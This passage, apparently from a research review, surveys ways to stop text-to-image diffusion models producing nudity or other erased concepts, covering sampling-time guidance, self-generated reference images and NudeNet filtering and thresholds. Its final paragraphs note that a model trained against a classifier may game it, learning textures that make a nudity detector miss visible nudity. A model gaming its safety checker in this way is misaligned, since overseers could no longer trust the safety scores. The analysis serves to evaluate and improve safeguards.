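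Immediately after each deletion, the researchers searched for a slightly altered version of the photograph that the model could still denoise easily. The easier this version was to denoise compared with the deleted photograph, the more likely the photograph was to return. Their method, LASTING, repeats this search during training and deletes the altered version it finds. In a test with 200 deletions, it lowered the return rate of one existing method from 34.2% to 4.5%.

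The problem also occurred in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After 30 memorised images were deleted, between 5.9% and 31.3% of the successfully forgotten cases returned. This still doesn't show whether the problem occurs with broad concepts such as nudity, which a model can express in many different images.

Results conflict on whether erased concepts return. The same paper cites earlier work on recovery after fine-tuning with unrelated prompts, and a report that erased styles rebounded during later erasures. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), however, reports that styles erased by its method never reappeared during later requests, with example images as support. In the experiment by George and colleagues, DUGE's average erasure score fell from 96% after one concept to 74% after ten. This average does not show whether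 early concepts returned or later ones never disappeared.

Developers can tell these cases apart only by testing each concept right after erasing it and again later. Testing every concept erased so far after each of 300 erasures would take 45,150 tests. If developers publish only the final model, 600 tests are enough to find which concepts have returned, with one test of each concept right after its erasure and another at the end.

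## Can generated images guide a model at sampling time?

Repeated erasure can ruin a model because each erasure changes its weights. Guidance during sampling leaves the weights alone and corrects the noise prediction at each step. A developer can extend the protection by editing a list of words or a folder of images. However, users of a published model can switch off the correction, just as they can switch off an output filter.

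### Adding images to a text-based safety term

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), an early method of this kind, adds a third term to classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing}) - \mu\,(\epsilon_s - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here ε_c is the prediction for the user's prompt and ε_s is the prediction for a fixed text that describes unsafe content. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt, 0.3 for the user's prompt, and 0.28 for the unsafe text. Ordinary guidance at ω = 7.5 gives 0.95, and a safety term with μ = 5 lowers this to 0.55.

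The weight μ varies across the picture and over time, and acts only where the prediction for the user's prompt is similar to the prediction for the unsafe text. Kim and colleagues object that μ also grows with the distance between the two predictions, although a large distance suggests that the picture is safe.

SLD works poorly when an adversarial prompt avoids the words on its list. On 1,000 such prompts from the MMA-Diffusion benchmark, it lowered the attack success rate only from 96.2% to 88.1%. Its results also depend heavily on the strength setting. When Kil and colleagues tested four strengths on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, the weakest produced full violations in 73.4% of images, compared with 50.6% for the unmodified model. The strongest produced full violations in 31.6%, but 11.4% of its images were irrelevant to the prompt.

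Li and colleagues applied Co-Erasing to SLD, using generated images of nudity to supplement the unsafe text. On the 4,703 risky prompts, the number of images classified as nudity fell by 82%, from 125 to 22, close to the 84% reduction they found when they added images to ESD. FID rose from 20.17 to 21.15.

Adding images may also strengthen the safety term overall, and stronger text guidance reduces nudity too. The small rise in FID suggests that the added strength isn't the whole explanation, but a comparison with text-only SLD at the same FID would settle the question.

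### Deriving a safe prediction

Safe Denoiser (Kim et al., NeurIPS 2025) needs no text description of what to avoid. A diffusion model estimates the finished picture at every step, and Safe Denoiser starts from this estimate. In theory, the estimate is an average of all the pictures x that could have produced the noisy picture x_t, weighted by how likely each one is.

Divide all pictures into safe and unsafe ones, and let π be the probability that x_t came from an unsafe one. The ordinary estimate is then a mixture:

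$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}} + \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe estimate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}} + \beta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The weight β is the odds that the picture is unsafe. Suppose the ordinary estimate of a pixel's brightness is 0.5, the unsafe estimate is 0.1 and π is 0.2. Then β is 0.25 and the safe estimate is 0.6. If π rises to 0.9, β rises to 9, so the correction becomes much stronger as the picture becomes more likely to be unsafe.

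The network supplies the ordinary estimate. For the unsafe one, Kim and colleagues use the weighted average of N unsafe reference images x⁽ⁿ⁾:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,x^{(n)}, \qquad w_n = \frac{q(x_t \mid x^{(n)})}{\sum_{m} q(x_t \mid x^{(m)})}$$

Here q(x_t | x⁽ⁿ⁾) is the probability density of getting x_t by adding noise to that reference image, which is higher for closer images.

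The implementation weights each reference image by its closeness to the current estimate, using a bell curve of fixed width σ. Suppose two reference images lie at squared distances of 4 and 14 from the estimate. With σ = 1, the nearer image gets about 150 times the weight of the other, so the method steers away almost entirely from that image. With σ = 3.15, the nearer image gets 1.7 times the weight, and the method steers away from a blend of the two. Kim and colleagues used the narrow curve with SLD and the wide one with SAFREE, a method that removes unsafe directions from the prompt's embedding.

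Calculating β exactly would require comparing x_t with all of the billions of safe training images. Kim and colleagues instead multiply the average closeness to the unsafe images by a constant that they tune. For text-to-image models, they also switch the correction off when the closeness falls below a threshold, and apply it only during the first 22% of denoising, because later the averaged reference images act like noise and spoil fine detail.

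The exact formula would produce only safe pictures, but these approximations remove that guarantee. If the reference set contains no examples of some form of nudity, the measured closeness may be low and the correction may never switch on. Using more reference images made the method safer in Kim and colleagues' tests and added little time. With 3,000 images, generating a picture took 4.29 seconds, compared with 4.22 for SAFREE alone.

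### Which images Safe Denoiser used

The reference set for nudity contained 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the 4,703 risky prompts and NudeNet scored above 0.6. For a broader test covering hate, violence and five other categories, Kim and colleagues used 3,000 images generated from the same prompts. Both sets were self-generated because version 1.4 was also the model being guided.

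They used real images for narrower targets, such as a memorised portrait, but did not compare real and generated images on the same target. That comparison would be easier here than for Co-Erasing because it requires no training. Researchers would only have to replace the 515 images and rerun the same prompts.

On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, Safe Denoiser, guided by generated images alone, worked nearly as well as SAFREE's text correction. The attack success rate was 63.3% with Safe Denoiser, 60.1% with SAFREE and 46.9% with both, so the two methods prevent partly different failures.

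The effect was smaller across the seven broad categories. Safe Denoiser alone lowered a classifier's average score for inappropriate content from 0.223 to 0.187 on 10,000 prompts from the CoPro dataset. Adding it to SAFREE lowered the average only from 0.153 to 0.144, and the score for illegal activity rose.

Two experiments with photographs show what can go wrong when the correction is used without a text-based method. In one, Kim and colleagues used photographs of Chihuahuas to stop an ImageNet model from drawing that breed. The share of the model's Chihuahua pictures that a classifier recognised fell from 68% to zero, but the share for the other 999 classes also fell, from 76% to 14%. The researchers applied the correction in the middle of denoising, so the damage may not carry over to the settings used for nudity.

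In the other experiment, they tried to stop a face generator from drawing women, using 1,000 photographs of women as references. The share of women fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%. So even a large reference set can have little effect on a broad category, and a narrow set can harm unrelated content.

### Guidance that fades when it isn't needed

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the same formula in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, starting from a criticism of ordinary negative guidance. Negative guidance with a constant strength targets the distribution P(x) / P(c | x)^λ, which also underlies ESD. This distribution gives extra weight to images that are extremely unlike the unwanted concept c, even when less extreme images were already acceptable.

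Suppose the unwanted concept is an egg, and two pictures contain one with probability 0.01 and 0.0001. Neither needs correcting, but at λ = 1 ordinary negative guidance makes the second 100 times more likely relative to the first. Koulischer and colleagues instead multiply each picture's probability by the chance that it does not show the concept:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P(x)\,\bigl(1 - P(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

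The two pictures are then multiplied by 0.99 and 0.9999, which hardly changes their relative probability. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the corrected score:

$$\nabla \log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \frac{P(c \mid x)}{1-P(c \mid x)}\,\bigl[\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x)\bigr]$$

As in Safe Denoiser, the fraction is the odds that the picture is unwanted. Koulischer and colleagues estimate these odds without a reference set. At each step, they compare how well the model predicts the next noisy picture with and without the unwanted condition. If the prediction is better with the condition, the estimated odds rise. Otherwise, they fall.

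For example, the estimate might start at 1% and grow by a factor of 1.65 per step. After six steps it would be about 20%, and the guidance strength would be 0.25. After nine steps it would be about 90%, and the strength would be 9.

Koulischer and colleagues tested guidance at sampling time on CIFAR-10 by removing airplanes, cars, birds or cats from a model's output. A second diffusion model, trained only on the class to be removed, provided the signal to steer away from. When few unwanted images remained, their dynamic guidance gave a lower FID and a more even mix of the other classes than constant negative guidance or SLD. The second model could also be trained on self-generated images, but they did not try this.

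They also ran a small test on Stable Diffusion 2 with five prompts. For the prompt "An English breakfast" with a negative prompt naming eggs and sausages, dynamic guidance changed the picture about as much as ordinary negative guidance did. When the negative prompt described a skyline instead, dynamic guidance left the picture almost unchanged, while ordinary guidance altered details such as a teacup. They measured only how much the pictures changed and did not check whether the eggs were gone.

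### When the push should be strongest

Dynamic guidance usually starts weak, because a very noisy picture gives little evidence of what it will become, but Safe Denoiser acts only at the start. The two approaches are compatible if the starting probability of unwanted content depends on the prompt. An unwanted object is unlikely in an average picture, but nudity is likely from the first step if the prompt is designed to produce it.

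Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, argue that early guidance is better in general. Their method, SGF, measures the distance between the current picture x and a set of unsafe images y_i with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Increasing this distance pushes the picture in the direction

$$\nabla E(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,Z(x)\,\Bigl[x - \sum_i w_i\,y_i\Bigr]$$

Z(x) is the average closeness to the unsafe images, so the push fades when none of them is nearby. The bracket is the difference between the picture and a weighted average of the unsafe images. This difference has the same direction as in Safe Denoiser when x is the network's estimate of the finished picture. The framework also includes Shielded Diffusion, which repels a picture only when it comes within a fixed radius of a protected image.

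The argument for early guidance comes from robotics, where similar mathematics keeps a machine away from obstacles. Let h be a safety margin that is positive for safe pictures and negative for unsafe ones. In the proof, ordinary sampling amplifies the margin, so an early push has time to grow. For example, if sampling doubles the margin by some deadline, a push that adds 1 to the margin at the start adds 2 by the deadline.

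However, the stated assumption only limits how much sampling can change the margin near the boundary. Sampling could still leave the margin unchanged, and then a late push would have as much effect as an early one. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, and the case for early guidance depends mainly on experiments.

In experiments on nudity, the researchers varied when guidance acted while keeping its total strength constant. Attacks succeeded least often when guidance acted only in the first 20 to 40% of sampling. With longer guidance, nudity sometimes reappeared and image quality fell.

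For memorised images, there was more of a trade-off. The researchers overtrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it copied its training photographs, then guided it away from those photographs. A measure of similarity for the most closely copied pictures fell from 0.437 to 0.317 with guidance throughout nearly all of sampling, and to about 0.33 with early guidance. But FID (lower is better) rose from 41.19 without guidance to 43.07 with the longer guidance, while it fell to 32.44 with the shorter.

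### Results under two judges

SGF used the same 515 generated images as Safe Denoiser, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table shows the NudeNet attack success rates that the methods' developers reported, next to the share of full violations that Kil and colleagues found in their own runs using a vision-language judge.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet / judge (%) | *To Generate or Not* prompts, NudeNet / judge (%) | MMA-Diffusion, NudeNet / judge (%) |
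|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.7 / 50.6 | 80.9 / 33.1 | 96.2 / 63.8 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 / 11.4 | 35.3 / 4.9 | 60.1 / 20.2 |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7 / 12.7 | 20.7 / 4.2 | 46.9 / 23.7 |
| SAFREE and SGF | 5.1 / 7.6 | 16.4 / 2.8 | 42.3 / 18.6 |

The generated images help considerably according to NudeNet, but according to the judge, Safe Denoiser adds almost nothing to SAFREE, and SGF adds a little. On the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, the judge labeled 35 more images as full violations with Safe Denoiser than without it.

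One possible reason is that the judge puts partial violations in a separate class, which the table leaves out. Safe Denoiser may mainly turn partly unsafe images into safe ones, which would improve the NudeNet score without lowering the share of full violations. NudeNet also selected the reference images, so the guidance may be particularly good at removing the features NudeNet detects.

The implementations may also differ. In Kil and colleagues' test, adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE brought ordinary pictures closer to those of the unmodified model, lowering FID from 8.96 to 7.44. A weaker overall correction would explain both the lower FID and the extra violations.

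The same judge's ratings showed a clearer benefit when one system had to suppress seven harmful concepts at once. The share of images that were relevant to the prompt and had no full violation was 41.9% with SAFREE, 50.0% with Safe Denoiser added and 47.4% with SGF added. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, the average for these concepts fell from 47.9% to 43.1% when Safe Denoiser was added and to 45.0% when SGF was added.

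### Steering away from the model's own errors

Self-generated images can also guide a model away from its general errors. SIMS, short for Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data, uses the fact that training a model on its own output tends to make its flaws worse. A developer generates images, fine-tunes a copy of the model on them and then uses the copy as a negative example at each sampling step:

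$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} - \omega\,\epsilon_{\text{self}}$$

To see why this can help, suppose the base model's error is e and the copy's is 1.5e. At ω = 1, the combined error is 2e − 1.5e = 0.5e. At ω = 2, the errors cancel, and at ω = 4 the combined error is −e, as large as the base model's but in the opposite direction. The method works only if self-training enlarges errors that the base model already has. The formula also amplifies any new, random errors in the copy.

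On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the base model had an FID of 2.56. Training it naively on its own images worsened this to 6.07, while using those images as negative guidance improved it to 1.73. The guidance requires running two networks at every step.

Neon, presented at ICLR 2026, avoids this cost by making the correction in the weights. It briefly fine-tunes the base model on its own images, then reverses the change:

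$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - w\,(\theta_{\text{self}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The finished model is a single network that needs no special sampling. Neon argues that samplers usually favour high-probability pictures, so a model's output is less varied than the distribution it has learned. Training on this output tends to move the weights in roughly the opposite direction to training on real data, so reversing the move brings the model closer to the real distribution.

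For example, suppose brightness has a variance of 1.0 in real images and 0.9 in the model. The sampler produces images with a variance of 0.8, and brief training on them moves the model to 0.85. Reversing this change with w = 2 moves the model from 0.9 to 1.0. But if the model's variance had started at 1.1, the same procedure would have moved it further from the real value. It would also move the variance in the wrong direction if the sampler produced more variety than the model had learned. The reversal must stay small because weights far from the original can behave unpredictably.

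Neon can work with as few as 1,000 generated images, and it improved several kinds of image generator, including diffusion models. Its best FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels was 1.02, for a model that generates images piece by piece. Applying Neon to that model used 0.36% more training compute.

Self-NPO, presented at AAAI 2026, applies a similar idea to human preferences. An earlier method trained a negative model to produce pictures that people dislike and used that model as the negative side of classifier-free guidance, but the training required preference labels or a model that predicts them. Self-NPO instead creates the negative model by fine-tuning the original model on its own output, and it stops generation early to save compute. It improved image quality and agreement with human preferences in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other models, using less than 1% of the earlier method's training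 compute.

### Would these gains carry over to safety?

SIMS and Neon measure image quality, mainly with FID, and Self-NPO measures quality and preference. None of these results shows that a model produces less nudity or resists adversarial prompts better.

For the gain to carry over to safety, self-training would have to make unsafe content more common, so that steering away from the self-trained copy makes it rarer. But self-training could easily make unsafe content rarer, and guidance would then increase it along with other rare kinds of picture, improving variety but reducing safety. Suppose a model produces nudity in 2% of its pictures, and training on its own typical output lowers this to 1%. Guidance with ω = 1 aims roughly for the distribution P_base² / P_self, which would raise the share of nudity to about 4%.

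A better FID may conflict with safety if the real images contain unsafe content. For example, a model that matches unfiltered web images more closely should also come closer to their share of nudity.

Developers could instead fine-tune the copy only on self-generated unsafe images. The difference between the copy and the base model would then represent the unsafe concept, but it would also include general errors from self-training and anything else the images had in common. As with matched pairs in erasure, a second copy trained on safe versions of the same images could cancel much of this:

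$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{base}} - \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{safe}})$$

Developers could also apply this subtraction to the model's weights, as in Neon. This would suit published models better because users could not simply switch it off. A test would have to include indirect and adversarial prompts, since the two copies may differ on ordinary requests for nudity but hardly at all on a prompt such as "rhodesian".

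## How well does a classifier filter clean a generated dataset?

Generated images are useful for training or guidance only if they show the concept, and a prompt does not guarantee that. A plain prompt rarely produced a parachute, so Li and colleagues added phrases to it. For every concept, they also ran a classifier over the generated images and discarded those with low scores. They do not report the cut-off or how many images they discarded, so it is unclear how much the filter changed their reference sets.

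### What a filter keeps and loses

Suppose a model generates 200 images from a prompt for churches, and 120 of them show one. Of these, 108 show a church from outside and 12 show an interior. The filter keeps 95% of the exteriors, 40% of the interiors and, by mistake, 10% of the 80 images without a church. On average, this gives:

| Image | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior | 108 | 102.6 |
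| Interior | 12 | 4.8 |
| No church | 80 | 8.0 |
| Total | 200 | 115.4 |

Filtering raises the share of images that show the concept from 60% to 93%. But interiors fall from 10% to about 4.5% of the true examples, so the filtered set is less varied.

In general, a filter multiplies the model's distribution by the probability a(x) that the classifier accepts the image x:

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)\,a(x)}{A}$$

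A is the average acceptance rate, which is 57.7% in the example. Filtering changes how common each kind of image is in the generated set, but it cannot add new kinds. If the classifier rejects every image of some kind, that kind disappears from the set.

Generating more images helps only partly. Filling the set back up to 200 takes about 347 attempts, or six minutes at the speed Li and colleagues report. The refilled set would contain about 8 interiors, fewer than the 12 in the unfiltered set. Getting 12 through the filter would take 500 attempts.

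How far a filter can raise purity depends on the prompt. Let π be the purity before filtering, π′ the purity afterwards, φ the acceptance rate for images with the concept and ψ the rate for images without it. Then

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\varphi}{\psi}$$

In the example φ is 89.5% and ψ is 10%, so the filter multiplies the odds by about 9. If only 5% of the images had shown a church, the filter would have raised purity to just 32%. Li and colleagues were therefore right to fix the parachute prompt instead of relying on the classifier. When a prompt nearly always produces its concept, as "a photo of nudity" does, a filter has little to remove and mostly risks discarding unusual examples.

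A person could check the classifier's work on a set this small. In the example, reviewing the 85 rejected images would recover about 7 interiors and 5 exteriors, and would take just over four minutes at three seconds per image. Manual review is harder to justify for violent or sexual images, or for datasets with tens of thousands of images.

### What repeated filtering does

Running the same filter on the same images again changes nothing, because an image that passed once will pass again. Repeated filtering matters when developers train the generator on the images they kept, generate new ones and filter those. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods that fine-tune an image model on its own highest-scoring output. Clark and colleagues regard one of these methods, which generates new images over several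 rounds, as a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

Suppose each new model reproduces the proportions of exteriors, interiors and failures in its training data exactly, and the filter accepts each kind at the same rate as before. After T rounds, the distribution is

$$p_T(x) \propto p_0(x)\,a(x)^T$$

where a(x) is now the acceptance rate for images of that kind. For the church example, this gives:

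| Rounds of filtering | Images that show a church (%) | Interiors among the churches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 99.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 0.8 |

The first round provides most of the gain in purity, but every round more than halves the share of interiors. Eventually only the form with the highest acceptance rate remains, even if the rates differ very little. If the classifier accepts one form 95% of the time and another 94% of the time, the ratio of the second to the first falls to about 35% of its original value after 100 rounds.

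Adding unfiltered images from the original model prevents this collapse. If λ is the share of filtered images in each round's training data, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,p_0(x) + \lambda\,\frac{p_t(x)\,a(x)}{A_t}$$

The first term ensures that every form keeps at least 1 − λ of its original share. With equal parts of both kinds of image, interiors settle at about 5.2% of the churches, but the unfiltered images also bring back failures, so purity settles at only 79%.

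Most erasure methods avoid this problem because they filter their reference images only once. It could arise if developers repeatedly added an erased model's failures to the reference set, since the set would never include forms of the erased concept that the detector misses.

### Filtering by internal features

Self-consuming loops, in which each model trains on the previous one's images, damage a model even without a filter. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to slow this damage by removing the least realistic images before each round, in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*. In every round, their filter uses features from the narrowest layer of the first diffusion model's denoising network, which was trained only on real images.

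They first looked for a sign of deterioration in the features. For real images, features from different classes point in largely separate directions. Orthogonal low-rank embedding (OLE) measures how much the classes overlap:

$$\mathrm{OLE} = \sum_{c} \lVert M_c \rVert_* - \lVert M \rVert_*$$

Each column of M_c is the feature vector of one image in class c, and M contains the feature vectors of all the images. The norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which grows as its columns spread over more directions. If two classes have one image each, with feature vectors of length 1, OLE is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59 when they are identical.

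In a loop that used only synthetic images, OLE rose with each generation for both handwritten digits and celebrity faces. But OLE measures a batch as a whole, so it cannot identify which images in the batch are poor. When a batch mixed images from several generations, its OLE correlated only weakly with their average age, and selecting batches by OLE worked barely better than choosing them at random.

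Latent-space filtering therefore scores each image separately. Cai and colleagues train a simple classifier on the features of real images and use its confidence in the image's own label y:

$$\xi(x, y) = \frac{e^{o_y(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{o_c(x)}}$$

Here o_c(x) is the classifier's raw score for class c. In each round, the current model generates new images, which are added to the real and synthetic images from all earlier rounds. The filter keeps the 1,000 images with the highest confidence, and the next model trains on those. The classifier needs training only once. It has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million for the diffusion model used on faces.

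Over five rounds, this filter gave a lower FID than the other methods that used a fixed number of training images. Precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of real images that the model's output covers) were about the same as with random selection from the accumulated images. SIMS, which steers a model away from a copy trained on its own images, became unstable when Cai and colleagues repeated it over several rounds.

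The stable recall is encouraging because this kind of filter could easily reduce variety. The face experiment has only four classes, which combine gender with smiling or not smiling. A realistic face with a faint smile may still get low confidence. Five rounds may be too few for a loss of variety to show, or recall may be too coarse to detect it.

The filter also kept more real images than random selection did, which probably explains part of its advantage. A reference set for erasure usually contains no real images, so that part of the advantage would not carry over. Developers would also need real, labelled images to train the classifier, and those are hard to obtain for the concepts they most want to erase.

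Cai and colleagues support the confidence score with a theorem for two classes whose features occupy r-dimensional subspaces at an angle θ, with noise of variance σ². It gives an upper limit on the average confidence:

$$\xi(\theta) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2(\sigma^2+1)}\,\varsigma(r\sin^2\theta)$$

where ς is the logistic function. This cannot hold in general. If the two subspaces coincide, the classifier can only guess and its confidence is 0.5, but for σ² = 1 the formula gives a limit of 0.125. The fraction probably belongs inside the logistic function, since r sin²θ / (2σ²(σ² + 1)) is the average log-likelihood ratio between the classes in this model. The case for the filter therefore depends on the experiments.

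### NudeNet's errors and thresholds

For nudity, the classifier is usually NudeNet, which produces many false positives. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, warn that it sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for exposed breasts. They could not review all their images by hand, so they do not treat small differences between models as significant.

NudeNet offers both a classifier, which rates a whole image as safe or unsafe, and a detector, which finds exposed body parts. Kim and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 for the classifier and 0.5 for the detector. The classifier flagged 73.6% of images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the detector flagged 33.4%. After erasure with ESD, they flagged 9.2% and 1.8%. Some of the gap is intentional, because the classifier also responds to sexual content without exposed body parts. A filter based on the classifier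 would therefore collect images of a broader concept than one based on the detector.

Some of the images that NudeNet flags unexpectedly do contain nudity. On prompts about ordinary human behaviour that should not produce nudity, Kim and colleagues' detector flagged 14% of the unmodified model's images, but only 1% after ESD was used to erase nudity. Erasing nudity should not remove balls or fruit, so most of the 14% probably showed bodies.

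The detector's threshold varies widely between studies. Li and colleagues used 0.75 to score Co-Erasing, and Kim and colleagues used 0.5. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used NudeNet's default of 0.2 to test newer models, including some that generate an image in four steps. A detection with a score of 0.4 therefore counts as nudity only in the third study.

Selecting reference images and evaluating safety need different thresholds. A high threshold gives a purer reference set, because images that pass it are more likely to show nudity. But it makes a safety test more lenient, because it excludes uncertain detections that may be real. A low threshold misses less nudity but also counts more harmless images.

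Ziv and Sharif found that NudeNet broadly agreed with SD-Checker, the safety filter from early Stable Diffusion releases, and they cite evidence that both agree with human annotators. This supports using NudeNet on the explicit prompts they chose, but its detections can be much less reliable after successful erasure. Suppose it finds 95% of nude images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 80% of the images show nudity, about 99% of its detections are correct. If erasure reduces nudity to 2% of the images, only about 28% of its detections are correct.

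Trying each prompt several times increases the rate of false positives per prompt. Ziv and Sharif also report NudeNet@k, which counts a prompt as unsafe if the detector flags any of k images, with k set to 5, because a user can keep trying. But if the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless images independently, it will flag 9.6% of harmless prompts over five attempts.

### When one classifier selects and scores

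Errors are harder to notice if the same classifier chooses the reference images and judges the erased model. Suppose 1,000 test prompts produce 540 church exteriors and 60 interiors before erasure. The filtered reference set contains few interiors, so after training 10 exteriors and 50 interiors remain. The classifier from the earlier example would recognise about 30 of these 60 churches. Ignoring false alarms, the reported attack success rate would be 3%, when the true rate is 6%.

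A classifier that missed more interiors would make the result look better. If it recognised only 5% of them, the reference set would contain almost none, and the reported rate for the same 60 churches would be about 1.2%.

It is unclear whether Co-Erasing used the same classifier to filter its reference images and to score its results. Li and colleagues scored nudity with NudeNet and filtered the reference images with a classifier that the attacks also require, which may have been NudeNet too. For objects, they judged the results with CLIP, and a CLIP image encoder also processed the reference images during training. Features that CLIP represents poorly could therefore affect both the erasure and its evaluation, even without a shared filter. Safe Denoiser clearly uses NudeNet for both filtering and scoring, and its advantage over SAFREE alone nearly vanished when a vision-language model judged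 the images.

Clark and colleagues' experiments indicate how much training on a score can raise it. They used HPSv2 and PickScore, two models that predict which images people prefer. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.2695 on HPSv2. It scored 0.3536 after training to maximise HPSv2 and 0.2870 after training to maximise PickScore, a gain about a fifth as large. Both predictors started from the same CLIP model, so even this comparison may not be fully independent.

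A second detector can reveal images the first one missed and help estimate how many there are. Suppose the first detector finds 30 images of churches, the second finds 40, and 20 appear in both sets. If the detectors miss images independently, the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. But if both tend to miss church interiors, their misses are not independent and the estimate will be too low.

Human labels avoid this if people also check images that no detector flagged, because checking only the flagged images reveals false alarms but not missed churches. If they check 300 random unflagged images and find no church, then with 95% confidence, less than about 1% of all unflagged images contain one.

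### Reweighting instead of discarding

Developers could partly correct a filter's bias by weighting each image it keeps by the inverse of the acceptance rate for its type. In the church example, each remaining interior would get a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and each exterior 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which restores the original ratio. Estimating the acceptance rates requires a small hand-labelled sample, and the weighting makes the remaining interiors count more without recovering the lost ones.

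George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, apply reweighting to the model's whole output. They look for the distribution closest to the original model's that keeps the average evidence of the target concept below a limit. For a prompt y, the solution has the form

$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x \mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

The energy E(x) increases as an image shows the target more clearly, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the filtering formula with an acceptance probability of e^(−E). An image with an energy of 0 always passes, and one with an energy of 2 passes 13.5% of the time. A company could get the same distribution by randomly accepting the original model's images at these rates and drawing replacements for the rest. TILDE instead trains the model to produce the distribution directly.

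George and colleagues calculate the energy from s(x), the CLIP similarity between the image and one or more short descriptions of the target:

$$E(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \\ \lambda\left(e^{\alpha(s(x)-\tau)} - 1\right) & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is 0.22, and λ and α determine how quickly the energy rises above it. TILDE needs no stored reference images, because the model in training generates an image for each prompt and learns from that. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished picture and learns how far to correct the original model's direction:

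$$h(z_t) = -\bar{\alpha}_t\,\nabla E(\hat{x}) + g(z_t)$$

The first term points towards lower energy. Its weight grows as the noise disappears, because the estimate x̂ becomes more reliable. The learned term g corrects for errors in the estimate. The training method comes from GFlowNets, which learn to sample outputs in proportion to a given score instead of searching for the highest-scoring output.

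Tests on Pikachu show that both the threshold and this kind of training matter. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL judged the images, so TILDE did not depend on CLIP for both training and evaluation.

| Training for Pikachu | Target erased (%) | Related concepts kept (%) | General concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE, threshold 0.22 | 99 | 76 | 88 |
| TILDE, no threshold | 100 | 8 | 49 |
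| Reinforcement learning on the same energy | 98 | 61 | 33 |

The energy needs a threshold because it would otherwise penalise even slight similarity to Pikachu, which ruins related characters. But an unusual drawing of Pikachu that scores below the threshold of 0.22 gets no penalty, so reweighting can still miss rare forms. George and colleagues found that raising the threshold further made erasure much worse and protected related characters only slightly more.

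Adding prompts for related concepts to the training raised the share of related concepts kept from 76% to 84% without weakening erasure. For four everyday objects, TILDE erased the target more often than DUO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images (97% of tests versus 91%), but kept fewer related concepts (72% versus 76%).

The formula also shows why a prompt that names the target needs a strong penalty. Suppose 98% of the original model's images for such a prompt show Pikachu, each with an energy of 5. Only 0.7% of them would pass a filter, but because just 2% of the original images don't show Pikachu, it would still appear in a quarter of the final output. Raising the energy to 10 would lower this to about 0.2%.

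Reinforcement learning on a classifier's score resembles repeated filtering more than a single reweighting, because it favours the highest-scoring images over a representative mix of acceptable ones. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on an aesthetic score, its pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic classifier's units did not prevent this. For limiting overfitting to a score, scaling down the weight changes after training worked better than stopping early or penalising differences from the original model.

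Another experiment used an object detector to discourage pictures of people. Before training, most images for a prompt about a farmers' market had people in the background. Afterwards, all of them contained only vegetables. That was the goal here, but training against a nudity detector could unintentionally remove people too, since an image with no person passes the detector just as well as an image of a clothed person.

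A model can also get the desired label from a classifier without making the intended change. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion so that a classifier would label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. A model trained against a nudity detector might similarly learn textures that cause the detector to miss nudity that people can still see.
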